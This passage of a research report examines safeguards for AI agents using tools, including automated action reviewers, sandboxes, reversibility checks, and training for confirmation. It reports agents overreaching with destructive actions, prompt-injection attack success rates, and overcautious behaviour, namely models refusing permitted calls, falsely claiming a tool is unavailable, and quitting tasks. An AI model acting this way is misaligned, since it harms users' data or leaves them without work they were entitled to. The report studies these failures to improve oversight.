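Out of 1,000 harmless calls, the first stage would stop 85 and the second would release all but four of them. The second stage also releases some dangerous calls, so the share of missed overreach rises from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

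The second stage is worth those misses if a false block costs enough. Suppose an agent makes the 10,000 calls in the first dollar example, with $21,000 of expected damage, and the reviewer has the error rates in the table. The first stage alone would prevent about $2,200 more damage than both stages together, but it would block about 810 more harmless calls. The second stage is therefore worth using if each false block costs more than about $2.70, and a block that ended a $20 task would cost far more than that.

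In auto mode, a false block is usually much less disruptive because the agent can try another approach. Even at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block, so if every block ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail. With retries, the agent loses a little time instead. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless calls, on average, to collect 20 false blocks, though three in a row is more likely when it keeps trying to do the same harmless thing.

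In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the pull request's history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions, but they did more harm than good.

We can learn little from these results about undocumented tools. A model can tell from a command's text that it overwrites history, but neither the reviewer nor the agent can see `tidy_folder`'s code. The user asked for the folder to be tidied, so the call would look authorised and harmless. Anthropic hasn't published the reviewer's catch rate for tools whose effects are hidden, and it could be much lower than 83%.

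### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions flagged by safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and there was a gap at every level of severity. Anthropic didn't report how often the systems flag each kind of session, so these percentages don't show how often either mode leads to harm in everyday use. Suppose the systems flag 1,000 out of every million manual sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If they also flag 1,000 out of every million auto-mode sessions, 24 would contain serious harm. But if they flag 3,000, perhaps because agents in auto mode work for longer and do more that looks suspicious, 72 would. Auto mode would look worse than manual approval if the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often.

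Selection could also affect the 2.4%. If false blocks can get a session flagged, the auto-mode group would include extra sessions in which nothing went wrong, which would lower the percentage even if auto mode prevented no harm. Users also chose their own mode, and the data came only from accounts that had agreed to its use for training and analysis.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that, starting the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their accounts. The published safety figures are all for Claude Code, where version control can often undo a mistake. An app that works with mail and calendars may have no equivalent, and the reviewer's error rates could differ there.

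### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI relies on the sandbox first and uses a reviewer only at the sandbox's boundary. Auto-review, released for Codex in April 2026, has a model review requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, such as a command that needs network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says it also covers MCP calls that need approval because of their safety labels. Codex's pessimistic default normally requires approval for a tool without labels, so the call to `tidy_folder` would go to the model for review.

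*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review therefore removed nearly all of the 720 prompts that a person would have had to answer under manual approval.

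Because a 99% approval rate doesn't show that the approvals were right, Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. The rate for attacks fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers considered most of the misses too minor to block. These rates aren't comparable with the 17% of overreaching actions that auto mode missed, because that figure comes from real cases.

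An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much Auto-review helps. Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios with hidden instructions, ten times each, through a set of MCP tools for controlling a browser. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without review and 5.83% with Auto-review. Attacks on three Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts without auto mode and in none with it, so the reviewer had almost nothing to prevent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

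The two reviewers also see different information. Auto-review reads the agent's messages and the results of earlier calls, both of which auto mode removes from its reviewer's input. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It could in principle read the code of a local `tidy_folder`, though OpenAI says it makes such checks only rarely. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer sees this approval when it reviews the action again.

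OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to make automated review the default for its users. In September 2026, its Chinese-language permissions page, *权限*, still recommended starting with manual approval for most tasks, and people had to turn on Auto-review in the desktop app's settings before they could choose it. But manual approval has become less strict. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that Codex has retired a setting that prompted before every change, and now prompts only when an action would go beyond the sandbox. Inside OpenAI, most use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the text it processes, was already running with Auto-review in April. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a setup that combines Auto-review with a compulsory sandbox and a list of expected network addresses. Unfamiliar addresses need approval, so the default for websites is pessimistic.

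### Blocking calls that nobody can reverse

A host can also check whether there is a known way to reverse a call, instead of whether the call looks dangerous. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this before the call runs. Some earlier systems also plan for recovery, but they act after something has gone wrong, for example by running a prepared cancellation for each completed step.

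POLAR needs a person, whom the researchers call a curator, to describe how each tool that changes something could be reversed. Each possible reversal gets a score between 0 and 1:

| What the curator knows about the call | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | The curator's confidence in this |
| It is reversible under some condition | The same if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
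| Another tool reverses it at a cost, such as a fee | The confidence × (1 − the cost) |
| It uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| It affects the outside world, such as by sending an email | 0 |

If a reversal takes several steps, the lowest score counts. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no reversal or the score is below 0.80. Suppose the curator is 95% confident that a tool called `restore_folder` reverses `tidy_folder`. The score is 0.95, so the call can run. If restoring the files loses their dates, and the curator rates that loss at 0.2, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR blocks the call. POLAR always blocks a tool that changes something and has no entry.

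Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average score per task, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
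| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

With POLAR, scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations, and the two models that did best on the airline tasks without it mostly got worse with it. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may be entitled to request. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

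The airline gains may not come from the search for reversals. The airline's tools have no exact reversals, so when the researchers allowed only those, POLAR blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Presumably many airline tasks call for leaving the booking alone, so an agent that can't change anything gets them right.

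Each new set of tools needs its own entries. A language model can draft them, but a person must approve them, and Kang and colleagues didn't measure how long this takes. For `tidy_folder`, the curator would have to find out whether it archives files or deletes them, probably by reading its code. By then the tool would no longer be undocumented, and an accurate label might be enough. POLAR's advantage over MCP's current labels is that it can record how to reverse an effect and what the reversal costs.

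### When nobody is available

Agents often work overnight or as part of another program, where a question may go unanswered for hours. The methods then behave quite differently.

| Method | What happens with nobody there |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | It works as usual, but calls that need to leave it fail or go to an automated reviewer |
| Backup or undo | The damage remains until somebody notices it |
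| Preview | It helps only if a model reads it |
| Approved plan | The agent can carry out the plan but has to stop if it needs to depart from it |
| Auto mode | The agent retries after a block, and the run ends after three blocks in a row or 20 in total |
| Auto-review | The agent looks for a safer way, and its turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews |
| POLAR | It refuses the call, unless the operator has set it to ask for consent |

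Undo features with a time limit are risky for unattended work. If an agent deletes a Railway volume on Friday evening, the 48-hour limit for undoing the deletion expires before anyone returns on Monday. The operator could have the host send an alert after every deletion, or choose a longer limit.

For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines sandboxing with Auto-review and records what the agents do. The combination makes sense because the sandbox limits the damage from calls that the reviewer wrongly approves, and the reviewer lets the agent leave the sandbox when it has a good reason to.

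Ending a run can also leave a task half done. If the run ends after an agent has moved half of the reports to an archive, the team may find neither folder complete in the morning. The host should record which steps the agent finished, and the operator can have the agent leave any irreversible steps until last.

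## Can a model be trained to be careful with unfamiliar tools without becoming over-cautious?

A model that could judge when to stop would depend less on sandboxes and reviewers. It needs to learn to confirm with the user when a call's effect is destructive or unknown, and otherwise to proceed. But the examples it learns from can fit several rules. If every example of confirming involves a tool called `delete_event`, the model may learn to confirm before `delete_event` and still call `cancel_order` without asking. If the examples contain many refusals, it may learn to avoid tools altogether.

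### Knowing that an action is risky

Models already seem to know a lot about risk. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 328 risky situations. The models recognized risky actions described in general terms more than 98% of the time. When they were shown the full record of an agent taking the action, the rate fell to between 60 and 88%. When they were put in the agent's place, only 5 to 26% of their next actions were completely safe.

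The first figure makes the models look better than they are, because every case was risky and a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. The last makes them look worse, because the situations came from runs in which an agent had already done something dangerous. The models are also old. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that training has to change what a model does, not just teach it more facts about danger.

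Teaching a model to refuse in conversation may not be enough either. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how five models handled unsafe requests in chat and through tools. In the worst case, a model made the tool call for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. The requests were openly unsafe, so the result isn't about tools with unknown effects, but it is a reason to train on tool calls directly.

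### Training on what tools do

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated environment for this called EffectWorld. Each of its tools has one of four declared effects, and each effect implies a rule:

| Effect | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: computes an answer from its inputs | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
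| Read: looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write: makes a change that somebody can correct later | Move a meeting | Read the current data first |
| Destructive: makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete a meeting, send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

As in *When Neither Side Confirms*, "destructive" is broader here than in MCP and covers sending an email.

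A program checks the agent's work by replaying its calls on a fresh copy of the data, so no person or language model has to judge the result. A run counts as safe if the user confirmed a proposal before every destructive call, the agent read the data before changing it, and the agent never repeated a write that would take effect twice. The user is also a program, and it agrees to any proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong meeting.

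Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 6,000 worked examples that used 18 office tools, mixed with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. They tested it on three sets of tasks. The first had 498 tasks of the same kinds as in training. The second had 775 office tasks, including eight new kinds, with six irrelevant tools added as distractions. The third had 547 tasks in an online shop whose 17 tools never appeared in training.

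The instructions required the model to confirm before any irreversible action, but by default it saw only each tool's name, description and inputs, not its declared effect. These tools therefore lack a label for their effect but are not truly undocumented, since the description of a tool that places an order makes its effect fairly clear.

### Confirmation on familiar and unfamiliar tools

Training almost eliminated unconfirmed destructive calls on the office tools but made them more common in the shop:

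| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unconfirmed destructive calls, 498 office tasks | Unconfirmed destructive calls, 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94 | 7 |
| Trained without effect labels | None or almost none | 24 |
| Trained with effect labels | None or almost none | 19 |

The untrained model tended to ask before spending money but rarely before sending an email. Training on office work taught it to ask before sending emails but made it less likely to ask before making purchases. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the trained model decided when to ask for confirmation based on tools' names instead of their effects.

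To test this, they added the declared effects to the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples. The share of purchases the model made after confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but there were only 28 purchase tasks, and the overall drop in violations could be due to chance. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment can't show which one helped. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that two alternative sets of names were too few, and suggest renaming every tool in every example.

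The exact counts are unreliable. The main versions each come from a single training run, and when the researchers retrained another version with a different random seed, its unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 16 to 53, so a difference between 24 and 19 means little. The rise after training is somewhat better supported, because it also appeared in three other small models, which went from 1 or 2 calls before training to between 6 and 45 after it. But those models had completed at most 14% of the shop tasks before training, so their early counts may have been low because they rarely got as far as buying anything.

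### How examples of refusing spread

Training on the office tools did reduce one kind of over-caution. When a user asked to cancel a meeting and said there was no need to ask, the untrained model handled the task correctly 32% of the time and the trained model 100%. But the trained model never learned to ask which person the user meant when two had the same first name, even though its training included examples of asking for a missing time.

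The public examples caused a much larger problem. Some contained stock refusals, such as saying that the assistant had no access to a suitable tool. After training on these examples, the model's accuracy on one part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call functions correctly, fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. On 400 simple requests that all needed a call, it made no call in 374, and in 255 of those it claimed not to have the tool it had just been given. The same model completed 99% of the familiar office tasks, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

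Kovalenko and Redchych removed 1,751 examples with stock refusals from a set of about 21,000 and limited the number of public examples that began without a tool call. Accuracy recovered to 84.8%. But the filter also removed examples where the refusal was justified, and the model became worse at recognising when no available tool fitted a request. For instance, when asked for an external rate of return, it called a tool that computes the internal rate of return.

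They tried two ways to restore that ability. One was to add tasks where the necessary tool was missing, and the other was to add requests where the available tools were on the right topic but couldn't do the job.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct function calls | Off-topic requests declined | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.0% | 88.8% | 7 | 74.4% |
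| Trained on unfiltered data | 31.4% | 95.8% | 37 | 79.0% |
| Trained on filtered data | 84.8% | 75.0% | 24 | 82.6% |
| Plus missing tools | 87.0% | 75.0% | 42 | 77.9% |
| Plus tools that nearly fit | 86.7% | 89.6% | 64 | 73.9% |

The examples with missing tools didn't help with off-topic requests. The ones with tools that nearly fit restored the model's ability to decline, but unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop rose from 24 to 64. Success on refunds for delivered orders fell from 86% to 5% because the model now issued refunds without asking. It had apparently learned to call tools that fit and decline those that don't, but stopped asking the user to confirm when a fitting tool required it.

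The examples with missing tools had the opposite effect on a smaller model, Falcon3-3B. The model almost stopped calling shop tools, dropping from 6.2 calls per task to 0.01, and committed no safety violations there. But it completed only 17% of the tasks, about half as many as without those examples.

Showing the model its mistakes was no better. The researchers continued training with pairs of good and bad actions, where the bad ones included destructive calls made without confirmation. One standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. It reduced unconfirmed calls in the shop to 5, but the model completed 67% of the shop tasks, compared with 84% for a version given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore recommend writing a good example of every decision the model has to make,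 including asking, confirming and declining.

### Does caution survive later training?

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so a later stage that rewards finishing tasks could undo earlier safety training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Its 144 requests are mostly legitimate but carry some risk. The agent sees what each tool is for, so most of the uncertainty is in the request.

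In one example, a user asks the model to give a patient a larger dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order. After the training, it asked for the dose. Other language models scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The safety score rose from 1 to 3 after training, while the helpfulness score fell from 3 to 2.

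Plaut trained the models with DPO on pairs of runs whose scores differed by at least two points. The table shows the four models' average scores under the stronger of two training settings and includes GPT-5.1, which Plaut did not train, for comparison.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
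| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.35 | 2.54 |

About 84% of the safety gain survived the later helpfulness training, which is an encouraging sign that caution can last. But the helpfulness training may have been too weak to undo the gain, since on its own it left helpfulness unchanged (second row of the table). Plaut is sceptical of this explanation but hasn't ruled it out.

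The safer models were also less helpful. Across all the training runs, the change in one score explained 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both at once changed the balance between safety and helpfulness but did not remove the tradeoff. GPT-5.1 scored well on both, so an agent can be safe and helpful, for example by gathering information before it acts. The combined training may have failed because it used only 2,000 to 3,600 training pairs, while the other kinds used more than 10,000.

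### Telling the agent that it may quit

Instructions can also make an agent more careful without any training. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told 12 models that they must quit a ToolEmu task if they didn't know enough to judge whether their actions might do harm, or needed more information to act safely. The models were not to quit if they could safely learn more first. These instructions are close to a pessimistic default.

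| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 25% |

The average loss in helpfulness was only 0.03, partly because several models hardly ever quit. The five that quit more than a quarter of the tasks gained 0.73 in safety and lost 0.15 in helpfulness. Most models also started at around 1 out of 3 for helpfulness, so they had little to lose. The helpfulness score may also understate the loss. Plaut, who also worked on this study, later found that ToolEmu's standard instructions for scoring helpfulness partly measured safety, and removed those parts for the persistence study, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

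Every ToolEmu task has a risk built in, so neither study can show how often these agents would stop during ordinary work. An agent that quits 72% of risky tasks might quit few or many safe ones.

Telling the models that they could quit, without saying when, raised safety by only 0.17 on average. The detailed instruction worked best on the closed models, while most of the open ones barely responded. That fits DelegationBench, where three models followed an explicit rule almost perfectly. A written rule may achieve much in a strong model that a small one needs training for, provided the strong model can tell when the rule applies.

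### Is the trade-off fixed?

Some newer methods help agents complete more authorised tasks while also blocking more forbidden ones. Yang and colleagues created AgentBoundary, a benchmark that includes authorised tasks that look risky. They also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what has happened in the task so far, without changing the agent's own model. Across ten combinations of model and host, agents completed 18.2 percentage points more of the risky-looking authorised tasks on average, with gains in all ten. The share of forbidden tasks blocked rose by 5.4 points on average, though it fell in two of the ten.

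Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained three small models to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse. They report up to 50% less harmful behaviour with no loss on harmless tasks, including on benchmarks unlike the training data. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes another approach, which rewards a model for carrying out harmless requests, refusing malicious ones and checking with the user before sensitive actions.

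These results suggest that the trade-off Plaut found is partly due to the method and data, but they don't show whether the same is true for undocumented tools. *Beyond Task Completion* points out that such training has mostly used tools whose names and inputs make their effects clear. A model that has learned to check with the user before a bank transfer hasn't necessarily learned what to do with a tool described as "Tidies a folder".

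### What the training data needs

To teach a model to respond to effects, the data needs tools that are alike in everything else. Suppose a training set contains many versions of `tidy_folder`, all with the same name and inputs:

| Description | Other evidence | What the example should teach |
|---|---|---|
| "Moves old files to an archive" | Accurate labels | Run it |
| "Permanently deletes old files" | Accurate labels | Ask, unless the user has already authorised this deletion |
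| "Tidies a folder" | Readable code that archives files | Read the code, then run it |
| "Tidies a folder" | Readable code that deletes files | Read the code, then ask |
| "Tidies a folder" | None | Ask, and say what is unknown |

The model can't rely on the tool's name here, because it is the same in every row. Other sets should give harmless tools alarming names and destructive tools dull ones. They should also include a tool that can't do the job at all, so that the model is trained on declining, confirming and going ahead together. Kovalenko and Redchych probably ran into trouble when they added tools that nearly fit because the middle option, confirming, was missing.

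*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) applies a similar idea to chat models by matching harmless training requests to the cues that set off refusals. A training set could also vary what the tools do, the way AgentBoundary's matched tasks vary what the user has authorised.

The third row matters most for preventing over-caution. If every unfamiliar tool in the data were destructive, the model could learn to treat all unfamiliar tools as dangerous. At the 21% base rate, about four in five unfamiliar tools would be harmless, and the data should include them in roughly that proportion. Once the model has established that a tool is harmless, later examples should show it calling the tool again without asking.

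But if the hidden code in the last row only archives files, asking looks like a mistake in hindsight. A training method that scored each question by how the call would have turned out would punish about four in five questions about unknown tools, and the model would learn to risk running them without asking. The score should instead depend on what the model could have found out and how much harm a mistake would do. In a disposable test folder, for example, the right answer in the last row is to run the tool.

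*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) trains models to try out unfamiliar tools before using them for a task. This helps the models handle new tools better, but according to the paper, trying out a tool may be unsafe if the tool changes data. Training examples should therefore show the model reading the documentation or code first, and trying the tool only on a copy of the data.

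The developer also has to know what each training tool does. Labels from the MCP registry are too scarce and unreliable to provide this information. EffectWorld avoids the problem by using invented tools, and its declarations take little work to write. For real tools, somebody would have to run each one in a sandbox and record what changed.

Finally, the tests have to include tools and names absent from the training data, and a general function-calling benchmark to detect whether a model has stopped calling tools. They should also include larger models, because a stronger model might connect confirmation with effects after far fewer examples. EffectWorld tested models with up to 4 billion parameters, and Plaut tested models with up to 14 billion.
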